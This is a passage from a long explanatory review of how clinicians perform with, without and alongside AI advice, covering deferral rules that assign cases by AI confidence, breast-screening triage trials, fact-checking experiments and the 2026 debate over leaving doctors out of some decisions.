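Physicians did best when the AI gave a single recommendation, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less prescriptive advice to protect them from the AI's mistakes. They did significantly better with a single recommendation than when the AI listed options to avoid, but no form of advice was significantly better than none. With a single recommendation, they chose exactly that treatment more often than unaided physicians did (27% compared with 8%), and the increase was not clearly larger when the advice was good. But when the advice was poor, they often picked a slightly different treatment, and these adjustments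 led to much better decisions than choices further from the advice. Doctors can evidently use a bad recommendation as a starting point, which a count of accepted and rejected advice would not show.

### Comparison with the AI alone

Several of these experiments allow a comparison with the AI alone. The figure for CORA comes from the published counts, which imply 644 correct answers in 736 cases. Ranges cover clinicians with less and more expertise.

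| Experiment and measure | Unassisted clinician | Assisted clinician | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog X-rays, answering first | about 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Dog X-rays, advice first | | 91% | 94% |
| Mammograms, videos or explanations | | 64% | 73% |
| Skin questions, cited sources | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |
| Knee scans, advice first, no explanation | 77–81% | 81–85% | 80% |
| Sepsis, one recommendation | 47% | 56% | 32% |
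| ECGs, answering first, no explanation | 45–66% | 63–68% | 70% |
| ECGs, advice first, no explanation | 45–66% | 82–83% | 70% |

The AI's lead in accuracy on the dog X-rays was less meaningful than it looks. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who called every finding absent would have been 93% accurate. The AI missed 18% of the findings that were present, slightly more than the radiologists did, but was more accurate overall because it raised fewer false alarms.

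Assisted clinicians also beat the AI on the knee scans and the sepsis cases, but there the AI was only as good as unassisted clinicians, or worse. The ECG readers who saw the advice first are the only group in the table that beat an AI clearly better than unassisted clinicians. Their accuracy is surprisingly high. Less experienced readers were right 45% of the time without help and 83% of the time with an AI that was right 70% of the time. To reach 83%, they would have had to accept all the correct advice and still get 43% of the remaining cases right, as if the wrong advice had hardly influenced them. The experiment used only 20 recordings and made-up advice, so it needs repeating with a real AI before a hospital relies on it.

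## Assigning each case to the AI, the doctor or both

Training, warnings and workflow changes aim to make doctors better at using AI advice, whereas selective deferral changes who decides each case. A rule, usually based on how confident the AI is, assigns the case to the AI alone, the unassisted doctor or the assisted doctor, whichever has done best on similar cases.

### How to choose who decides

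In this invented example, a hospital has 1,000 past cases that doctors judged both with and without an AI's help. The hospital sorts the cases by the AI's confidence, meaning the probability the AI gives to its own answer. A 5% chance of disease counts as 95% confidence that the patient is healthy. The AI is well calibrated, so when it is 95% confident, it is right 95% of the time.

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI alone right | Unassisted doctor right | Assisted doctor right | Who should decide |
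| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 500 | 95% | 85% | 88% | AI alone |
| 80% | 200 | 80% | 76% | 82% | Assisted doctor |
| 60% | 300 | 60% | 70% | 67% | Unassisted doctor |
| All cases | 1,000 | 81.5% | 78.7% | 80.5% | |

When the AI is 95% confident, its advice helps the doctor, but she still rejects enough correct answers to do worse than the AI alone. When it is 60% confident, she is more accurate than the AI, and seeing its answer lowers her accuracy by three percentage points. If the hospital follows the last column, 84.9% of the decisions will be right, even if doctors get no better at using advice. That is more than the AI, the doctor or the two together would get right if they handled all the cases.

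A doctor should decide half of the cases, even though assisted doctors do slightly worse than the AI overall. If the hospital had looked only at the averages in the bottom row, it would have wrongly decided to leave doctors out.

A doctor's time also costs money, say $10 per reading. In the 60% group, 100 readings cost $1,000 and yield ten more correct diagnoses than the AI alone, or $100 per additional correct diagnosis. In the 80% group, the same $1,000 yields only two more, or $500 each. If a wrong diagnosis does $300 worth of harm, the doctor should take the 60% group and leave the 80% group to the AI.

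When a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, the hospital has to weigh each error by its harm. Suppose the AI gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of disease. If it clears them all, it misses ten cases. A doctor finds four of those ten but raises false alarms on ten healthy patients. If a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, her errors are as harmful as 11 misses (6 + 5), so the AI should decide. If a false alarm is only a quarter as bad, her total falls to 8.5, so the doctor should decide.

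### Dividing up the chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues did this calculation with the results of their chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and counted shared evidence twice. The calculation uses the radiologists' actual decisions with and without the AI, not the equation the researchers fitted to explain them, so doubts about the size of the automation neglect don't affect it.

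The researchers set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, about what they had paid per patient, and the cost of an AI prediction at zero. Like the typical participant, they counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis. They did not know what a missed diagnosis costs in dollars, so they tried values from $1 to $100,000. The main results are for airspace opacity, but other findings gave similar results.

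If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. At $100, a doctor's reading is worth its cost only if it prevents at least one missed diagnosis, or two false alarms, in every ten cases. Most missed diagnoses presumably cost far more than $100, so the results for high costs matter more in practice.

When a missed diagnosis is expensive enough that the price of a reading hardly matters, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI should handle the other 49% alone because involving a radiologist, with or without its prediction, would not improve the decisions. Compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case, the most accurate division of cases would reduce the harm from errors and save $4.90 per case.

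A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would work with the AI far more often. Above $100 per missed diagnosis, the share of cases that should go to such a radiologist with the AI's prediction rises steeply. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, but only because involving the radiologist would waste her time without changing the decision. The advice to have radiologists and AI work separately therefore depends on how these radiologists used this AI.

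Agarwal and colleagues considered only one finding at a time, which suits a patient whose doctor has a specific question. But many X-rays have to be checked for several findings. If the AI rules out an opacity but a radiologist still has to check the heart, the AI saves her little time. Radiologists might also behave differently once they knew that the AI had kept the easy cases. They might expect more disease in the cases they received, or change their answers to influence which cases they got.

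### Predicting the effect of a rule before trying it

A designer can choose both which cases people get and what AI information they see about each one, so the number of possible rules is enormous. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to predict the results of all these rules from a single experiment. The figures below come from the August 2026 revision.

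The researchers show people the AI's assessment x, the probability that the answer is "yes", and record V(x), the share of cases they then decide correctly. A calibrated AI that acts on its own assessment is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If people who see an assessment of 90% are right 82% of the time, V(0.9) is 0.82, and the AI should decide alone because it would be right 90% of the time. If people who see an assessment of 50% are right 62% of the time, they should decide, because the AI alone would be right only half the time.

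The shape of V also shows how much of its assessment the AI should reveal. In the researchers' experiment, people were right about 73% of the time when the AI's assessment was 24%, and 79% of the time when it was 81%. If a designer mixed equal numbers of these cases and told people only that the average assessment was about 52%, people's accuracy would fall to a little over 62%, the same as for cases where the AI's assessment really is about 52%. Showing the exact number is best whenever the curve bends upwards like this.

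This reasoning assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. An assessment of 70% must have the same effect whether every case given that assessment has a probability of 70%, or half have 50% and half have 90%. This assumption makes it possible to predict how people will respond to messages that nobody has tried.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method on fact-checking. The participants, American adults recruited online rather than clinicians, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had recalibrated its assessments. In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each while seeing the assessments. The researchers estimated V from these judgments and used the estimate to design several rules and predict their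 results. In September they tested the predictions on new participants.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI when confident; otherwise people who see its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people who don't see it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People who always see the assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People who see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
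| People without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Under the best rule, the AI decided when its assessment was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. This rule was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, so involving people helped. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

Showing those people the AI's assessment added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI had already decided the cases in which it was confident, and an assessment near 50% told people little about the rest. Even a statistical formula that combined people's answers with the AI's assessments on every statement reached only 75.3%. With the chest X-rays, by contrast, a radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have gained much from the AI. But if people must make every decision, as doctors usually must, the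 AI's assessments are well worth showing, because they raised accuracy by about 3.5 points.

The predictions were least accurate for people without the AI. They did better than expected, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. Their accuracy therefore depended on more than the probability they saw, which violates the assumption. The violation was small here because people's judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated within the true statements and within the false ones. The judgements of radiologists and an AI that read the same X-ray overlap much more, so V may predict their behaviour less well. Nobody has yet tested the method on doctors.

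### Too much faith in one's own evidence

The fact-checkers would have done better to follow the AI whenever it was confident. They may have undervalued the AI or overvalued their own evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky distinguished these explanations by estimating how good each person's own evidence was and how strongly it affected the final answers.

Overconfidence was the main problem. When participants who had seen the AI's assessment said that a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. They gave a weight of about 0.8 to the AI's evidence and 1.6 to their own, as estimated with the kind of equation used for the radiologists. The correct weight for both is 1. The researchers calculated that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting the neglect of the AI by only 0.1.

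The corresponding weights for the radiologists were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own evidence, so they gave the AI far too little weight but did not exaggerate their own evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, telling people about their own record would help amateurs more than radiologists. The tasks, AI systems and estimation methods also differed, so profession is only one possible explanation.

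Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was 100% than when it was 50%. This made their own evidence only slightly less accurate overall, mostly on statements the AI considered probably false.

### What a better AI would change

Once researchers know V, they can estimate the effect of a new AI without another experiment. They only need to know how often it gives each assessment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements:

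| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People who always see the assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who saw the assessment would have been slightly more accurate than the AI alone. With Sol, they would be more accurate than before but less accurate than the AI alone. The best rule for assigning statements still leaves about one in seven to people, but this improves the overall result by less than half a point because the AI is nearly as good as people on most of those statements.

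These are predictions, and they assume that people would respond to an assessment from Sol exactly as they did to the same number from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so the best rule might leave even fewer statements to people.

### Mammograms that no radiologist read

Researchers have studied deferral most in breast screening, where nearly all examinations are normal. In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues simulated a rule on past Swedish mammograms from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. The AI cleared the examinations with the lowest scores, and women with very high scores whom two radiologists had cleared would get further tests. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, a review, reports that such a rule could halve the radiologists' workload and find some cancers earlier. *Artificial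 Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes another simulation, in which the AI cleared low-risk examinations, recalled women with the most suspicious ones and left the rest to radiologists. This reduced false positives by 25.1% and workload by 62.6%, and any loss of sensitivity was within the margin set in advance.

Leibig and colleagues (2022) tested an approach they called decision referral, in which the AI decided the examinations it was confident about and referred the others to a radiologist. On past German mammograms, the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the combination was more accurate. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, learned from past cases when to accept an AI's answer and when to defer to a clinician, using the AI's confidence score and the clinicians' record. In both studies the researchers applied the rule to old cases,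 so they could not observe how radiologists would react to the new arrangement.

In March 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a trial that applied deferral to new patients. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied 31,301 women who attended screening in Córdoba, Spain, between 2022 and 2024. An AI called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations with a score of 1 to 7 counted as normal without anyone reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Each woman's examination also went through the usual process, in which two radiologists read it without AI. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives these results:

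| | Two radiologists without AI | AI strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations that nobody read | 0 | 19,917 (63.6%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalls that found cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy found 15.2% more cancers and led to 14.8% more recalls. The extra recalls were about as likely to find a cancer as the usual ones. The researchers had decided in advance that the recall rate should rise by no more than 5%, so the strategy failed that test. Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed, which doesn't fit a rise of nearly 15%. As in PRAIM, part of the gain was in carcinoma in situ, which may never cause harm. The AI strategy found 35% more of these cancers and 10.1% more invasive ones.

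The additional cancers must have been found in the other third of examinations, because nobody read the low-risk ones. In that third, the radiologists had the AI's marks and knew that it had rated every examination as relatively suspicious. This knowledge may also have made them more willing to recall women, a kind of reaction that Agarwal and colleagues could not include in their calculation. The trial had no group in which unassisted radiologists read only the higher-risk examinations, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the selection.

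The usual process found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. In 11 cases, the AI had rated the examination low risk, so nobody read it. The other 13 had evidently gone to the assisted radiologists, who did not recall the women. Finding the 11 by the usual process took nearly 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer. At $10 a reading, as in the chest X-ray calculation, that is roughly $36,000 per cancer, not counting the healthy women whom radiologists would also have recalled. Whether a screening programme should pay this depends on how much earlier detection would help those women. Radiologists could probably use the time to find more cancers elsewhere.

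Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered image. With tomosynthesis, the AI strategy reduced the workload by 65.5% but left detection and recall about the same. The gain in detection came from ordinary mammograms. A programme might therefore need a different cut-off for each kind of image.

The 11 also include only cancers that the usual process found. The unread examinations may have contained other cancers that would be found later, but the trial can't show whether the AI strategy would change the number of interval cancers, because every woman also had the usual reading. MASAI found no increase in interval cancers, but under its milder rule one radiologist still read each low-risk examination, as ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* explains. The "normal" tag that Eisemann and colleagues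 studied in Germany also left the final decision to radiologists.

### The argument for leaving doctors out

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, argued in *JAMA* that doctors may soon make AI perform worse. His co-authors were Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They expect AI to be ready to work alone on some clinical tasks, and maybe many, by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

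They first argue that AI already matches or beats doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on a subset of 302. They also cite the pooled analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person helped when people were better than the AI and did harm when the AI was better. If AI keeps improving, they conclude, adding a person will do harm on more and more tasks. They argue that doctors would do harm because experts are especially prone to override algorithms and because doctors who rely on AI may lose their skill.

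They make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes. This limits how much the chest X-ray and mammography results can support or undermine their claim. Two of the four also have a financial interest in the claim. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

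The fact-checking estimates support the central step of the argument, since with a better AI, assisted people went from slightly more accurate than the AI to less accurate. But the argument is mainly against having a doctor review every case. In the pooled experiments, "working together" usually meant that a person saw the AI's answer and then decided. As in the invented hospital, doctors can lower accuracy on average and still be better judges of the cases where the AI is unsure. Emanuel and colleagues would need to show that doctors no longer add anything even in those cases. For Sol and the fact-checkers that was nearly true, but doctors have contextual information that the fact-checkers lacked.

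### Simulated patients and real ones

Most of the evidence for AI working alone comes from written cases and simulated consultations, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI often beats doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors may then make the results worse. But he objects that patients don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which lay people who described a case to an AI got much worse diagnoses than the AI produced from the written case.

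Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer him in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They object that participants in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms. One participant reduced "the worst headache" of a patient's life to a bad headache, which a patient in that much pain would be unlikely to do. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own first counterexample, a Google system that physicians rated better than doctors at taking histories. The patients in that study were played by actors, who had learned their symptoms from a script.

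Their second counterexample involved 461 real visits to a virtual clinic. An AI questioned each patient in a chat and recommended treatment, and then a physician, who could read the AI's recommendations, saw the patient. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians'. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. Most patients had simple complaints, such as respiratory and urinary symptoms, and in 21% of cases the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. The AI was therefore rated higher on cases that a deferral rule would have assigned to it anyway, and the study can't show that it should also have handled the other 21%.

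In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better performance on such tasks may not make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. That trial tested assisted clinicians, so Emanuel and colleagues could reply that the clinicians failed to make full use of good advice. Only a trial with an AI-alone group could settle this, and current rules make one difficult.

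Wachter also thinks that patients will continue to value what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. He compares doctors to a hotel doorman, whose other services guests might miss if an automatic door replaced him. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Their objection holds only if AI would make fewer wrong diagnoses with the same patients, which is the point in dispute.

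### Who answers for a case without a doctor

*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that it is largely unsettled who would be liable for an AI's errors and how insurers should pay for care without a doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration has raised the idea of assessing generative AI devices somewhat as examiners assess physicians. Until the liability and payment questions are settled, hospitals have a reason to make a doctor responsible for every decision. They will then tend to use assisted doctors for every case, which was the worst arrangement in the chest X-ray calculation.

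Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model law, written by the American policy group the Cicero Institute, that would let states license AI services to diagnose and treat patients without supervision. Earlier versions failed to pass in Idaho and Iowa. Under the model law, a company would first get a two-year provisional licence, which would be granted automatically if the state failed to decide within 90 days. For a full licence, its AI would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". An AI could meet this standard on average and still do worse than a doctor on the cases where it is unsure, so the standard alone would not ensure that a doctor saw those cases.

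Some physicians would keep doctors responsible however accurate AI becomes. Parsons and Rodman argue that an AI can't weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and answer for the outcome, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Their argument is about treatment decisions, so it is a weaker objection to letting an AI clear normal mammograms. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that doctors should tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis, but would not give patients a right to a purely human one. Under that rule, a woman would be told if only an AI had read her mammogram.

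### Confident mistakes and lost skill

A rule based on the AI's confidence offers no protection when the AI is confidently wrong, as it was about the 11 unread cancers in Córdoba. Such mistakes could become more common if a clinic bought a new scanner or began to see different patients, because the AI's probabilities might no longer match how often people were ill. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky note that a designer can recalibrate an AI when conditions change slowly. But someone first has to find out what happened in the cases the AI decided.

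In breast screening, having radiologists check a small random sample would not reliably show whether the AI had begun to miss more cancers. In Córdoba, a 5% sample of the examinations that radiologists did not read would have covered about 1,000 women, and at the trial's rate they would have found one missed cancer in every two such samples. If the AI began to miss twice as many, they would find about one per sample, and nobody could distinguish that increase from chance. A programme would need to check far more examinations or spend years tracing the cancers that appeared later.

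Deferral also relies on doctors staying good at the cases the AI leaves them. Emanuel and colleagues cite evidence that endoscopists lost some of their skill after working with AI, and treat it as a reason to expect less from doctors, but it is equally a reason to be careful about giving cases to the AI. In the invented hospital, doctors were right about 70% of the cases on which the AI was 60% confident. If they fell below 60% for lack of practice, the calculation would assign those cases to the AI too, even though the AI had not improved, and the hospital would diagnose ten fewer of every hundred correctly than it did before.

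How much skill doctors would lose probably depends on which cases they stop seeing. The radiologists who worked with the AI in Córdoba found cancer in about 1 in 50 of the examinations they read, compared with about 1 in 160 in the usual process. They therefore got more practice at recognising cancer per hour of reading. But they saw far fewer typical normal mammograms, which radiologists also need to recognise.

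## When assisted doctors beat the AI alone and when they fall short

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people assisted by AI. Assisted people did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, but they did better than either alone when people were better than the AI. Emanuel and colleagues cite this analysis to argue against having a doctor review every AI decision, but the second result is also a reason to keep people involved.

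### What the pooled experiments found

The experiments used different scoring systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores vary from person to person), with a slight correction for small samples. If doctors' scores on a test had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.64 would mean an average gain of 6.4 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

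| Results included | Assisted people compared with unassisted people | Assisted people compared with the better of people and AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone (249) | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People stronger alone (121) | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The two figures in the bottom row are for the same comparison and differ only because they come from different statistical models. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 results separately, both figures were 0.39.

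The average loss of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) is a poor guide to any particular tool, because the results varied widely and almost none of the variation was due to chance. The preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) shows that assisted people beat the better of the person or the AI working alone in 140 of 315 results on decision accuracy. The gain over unassisted people may be somewhat exaggerated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish such gains.

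People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment they cite, which involved identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people using the AI were right 90% of the time. In another by the same researchers, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time alone, the AI was again right 73% of the time, and people using the AI were right 69% of the time.

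### Few signs of doctors and none of current AI

Vaccaro and colleagues don't report how many of the experiments were medical. The sample includes the skin lesion study by Tschandl and colleagues and the polyp video study by Reverberi and colleagues, along with many experiments on students and people recruited online. The search probably missed some medical research, because a paper's abstract had to contain a term such as "experiment" or "user study". Medical researchers often write "trial" or "reader study" instead, so the team could find those papers only by following citations.

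The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most predate advanced language models and many used simple classifiers. Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, assisted people scored −0.56 in the papers from 2020 and 0.11 in those from 2023. Over the same years, their score relative to the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.67. The later experiments may have used AI systems that were weaker relative to the participants, so the trend doesn't show that people have learned to work with an AI that outperforms them.

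In nearly all the experiments, a person and an AI made the same decision. In one of the three that divided the work, physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of individual patients, and the AI then made the final assessment. The AI was right 93% of the time with the corrections and 87% without them, compared with 75% for the therapists alone.

Participants also had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included a condition in which participants learned the right answers. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session without practice.

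Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, assisted people scored 0.12 higher with feedback and 0.17 lower without it, but neither difference was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers (0.30 higher with feedback and 0.31 lower without). None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. If feedback is the cause, the pooled average may understate how well assisted people could learn to do. It may still be realistic for radiologists, who often never find out whether they or the AI was right.

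### The 2026 reviews of language models

Reviews of clinicians working with language models, a newer form of AI, have reached a similar conclusion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that assisted clinicians did not consistently beat the AI alone in studies that compared clinicians alone, the AI alone and clinicians with AI. In three studies that measured time, assistance made no clear difference (0.4 minutes longer, 95% confidence interval −4.2 to 5.0). AI help improved the quality of clinical documents, but error rates of about 26% to 36%, measured as the share of documents with factual errors or in other ways, offset some of the benefit.

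A second review, by Mingyang Chen and colleagues, covers diagnosis and triage. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two reviews as showing that assisted clinicians do better than unassisted ones on several measures of diagnosis, but that the size of the benefit varies widely and the studies have a substantial risk of bias. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, for example, physicians who saw a model's ordinary answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without it, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Either difference could be due to chance.

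### How overlap and strength decide the result

In the model by Amin and colleagues, the same way of using advice can help with one AI and fall short with another. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the size of a tumour from several equally informative clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. If the AI has six clues and the doctor has four of them, the overlap is 4/6, or about 67%.

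The doctor sees only the AI's estimate, and she treats it as independent of her own. Her expected squared error is then

error = 1/T + 2S/T²

where S is the number of shared clues, and T is the doctor's clues plus the AI's clues plus the value, in clues, of what is generally known about such tumours. The first term is the error she would make if no clues were shared. The second is the cost of sharing, because repeated clues add no information and she counts them twice.

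A doctor with six clues and general knowledge worth another six has an error of 1/12 alone. With the six-clue AI, T is 18 and S is 4, so her error is 1/18 + 8/324, or about 0.080, which is 96% of her error alone. The table repeats this calculation for a weaker and a stronger AI with the same overlap, with the unassisted doctor's error set to 100. Amin and colleagues assume that the doctor gives the AI's estimate full credit, but the fourth row uses the weight of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists.

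| | AI with 3 clues, 2 shared | AI with 6 clues, 4 shared | AI with 9 clues, 6 shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted doctor | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI alone | 133 | 100 | 80 |
| Assisted doctor, double-counting | 101 | 96 | 90 |
| Assisted doctor, double-counting and discounting | 97 | 95 | 92 |
| Assisted doctor, combining correctly | 97 | 91 | 80 |

The weak AI makes the double-counting doctor's estimate slightly worse. With an AI as good as she is, her assisted estimate is better than either one's alone. The strongest AI helps her most, but adopting its estimate outright would be better still, because it already includes all six of her clues. At this overlap, assistance starts to help when the AI has more than four clues, and the AI alone becomes the best choice at about seven.

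Discounting advice by a fixed amount protects the doctor from the weak AI, which is less accurate than she is, and brings her almost to the best possible result. With the strongest AI, the same discount makes her less accurate. This would produce the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found even if people were no better at judging a weak AI's advice than a strong one's.

The share of clues that the doctor and the AI have in common matters as much as the AI's strength. If each has six clues, the assisted doctor's error is 89 when they share three, 96 when they share four and 104 when they share five. Amin and colleagues prove that when the overlap is below half, even a weak AI helps a doctor who double-counts the shared clues. In this example, once the overlap exceeds three-quarters, either the doctor alone or the AI alone always does better than the assisted doctor.

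A better AI does not necessarily overlap less with the doctor. If it improves by drawing more clues at random from the same sources, the proportion of its clues that the doctor also has stays about the same. Access to a new source, such as the patient's earlier scans, could change that proportion. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what doctors miss, even if that does not make it more accurate when it works alone.

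Nobody has yet measured the overlap between what a doctor and an AI notice when making a real diagnosis. They can notice different things even when they read the same material. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from doctors and AI systems gave better results than either group alone because the two groups made different mistakes. In those cases at least, a second opinion could improve the diagnosis if someone combined the two well.

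### The clinical studies side by side

In the last column of this table, the first percentage is the assisted clinicians' result and the second is the AI's. The percentages can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Task and study | Stronger alone | Form of advice | How far clinicians followed it | Assisted clinicians compared with AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed breast cancers (Nishikawa) | No AI-alone arm | Marks on the image | Accepted 29% of correct marks | No AI-alone arm |
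| German breast screening (Eisemann) | No AI-alone arm | Alert after a normal reading | Accepted 48% of alerts | No AI-alone arm |
| Primary care in Nairobi (Korom) | No AI-alone arm | Green, yellow or red signal | Not measured directly | No AI-alone arm |
| Chest X-rays (Agarwal) | AI, by the main standard | Probabilities | Weight of about 0.26 | Worse when the AI was confident of no disease, better when it was unsure |
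| Written diagnosis (Goh) | AI | Chatbot on request | Not measured | Worse: 76% and 92% |
| Treatment decisions (Goh) | AI | Chatbot on request | Not measured | About equal: 43.0% and 43.7% |
| Written diagnosis (Everett) | AI | Analysis of every case | Changed 64 of 147 answers when they had answered first | Not clearly different: 82–85% and 87% |
| Rare diseases (Chen) | AI | Answer shown after their own | Corrected about half of their errors in suspecting a rare disease and in first naming it | Worse: 10.0% and 21.3% of rare-disease cases right at all five steps |
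| Hormonal diseases (Huang) | AI | Diagnosis with evidence | Corrected 35–47% of their errors | Slightly worse: 48–56% and 57% |
| Skin lesions (Tschandl) | AI | Seven probabilities | Usually chose the AI's first choice when they switched | About equal: 77.0% and 77.7% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda) | AI | Answer with sources | Accepted 64% of corrections | Worse: 83% and 87.5% |
| Polyp videos (Reverberi) | Depends on how unclear AI answers count | Label on the video | Switched in about 69% of disagreements | Depends on how unclear AI answers count |
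| Polyps, answering first (van der Zander) | AI | Prediction after their own | Switched in 36.5% of disagreements | Worse: 77% and about 85% |
| Heart recordings, advice first (Cabitza) | AI | Simulated diagnosis | Not measured directly | Better: 82–83% and 70% |
| Polyps in routine practice (Oleksiw) | Endoscopists | Live label | Not measured directly | Better: 86% and 76% of adenomas |
| Sepsis treatment (Sivaraman) | Physicians | One recommendation | Chose it in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without it | Better: 56% and 32% |

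Excluding the chest X-rays, where the result depended on the case, the AI alone did better than unassisted clinicians in nine rows of the table. Assisted clinicians did worse than the AI in five of these rows, about as well in three and better in one. The row where they did better was the heart recordings, which had only 20 cases and used made-up advice. These results broadly match the pooled analysis.

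The two rows where clinicians were stronger than the AI fit this pattern less well. With the AI's advice, they beat the AI, but they had also done so without help, and neither study found a clear improvement over their unaided performance. The table offers little evidence that doctors benefit from an AI weaker than they are, although Vaccaro and colleagues found such a benefit on average.

How easily clinicians could adopt the AI's answer does not by itself explain these differences. Tschandl's participants could copy the top diagnosis, Everett's physicians received an analysis of every case, and both groups came close to the AI's performance. But the physicians in Goh's treatment study also came close, even though they had to question a chatbot themselves. The rare-disease system gave its answer automatically, yet clinicians using it still performed far worse than the system alone.

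### Why doctors discount advice

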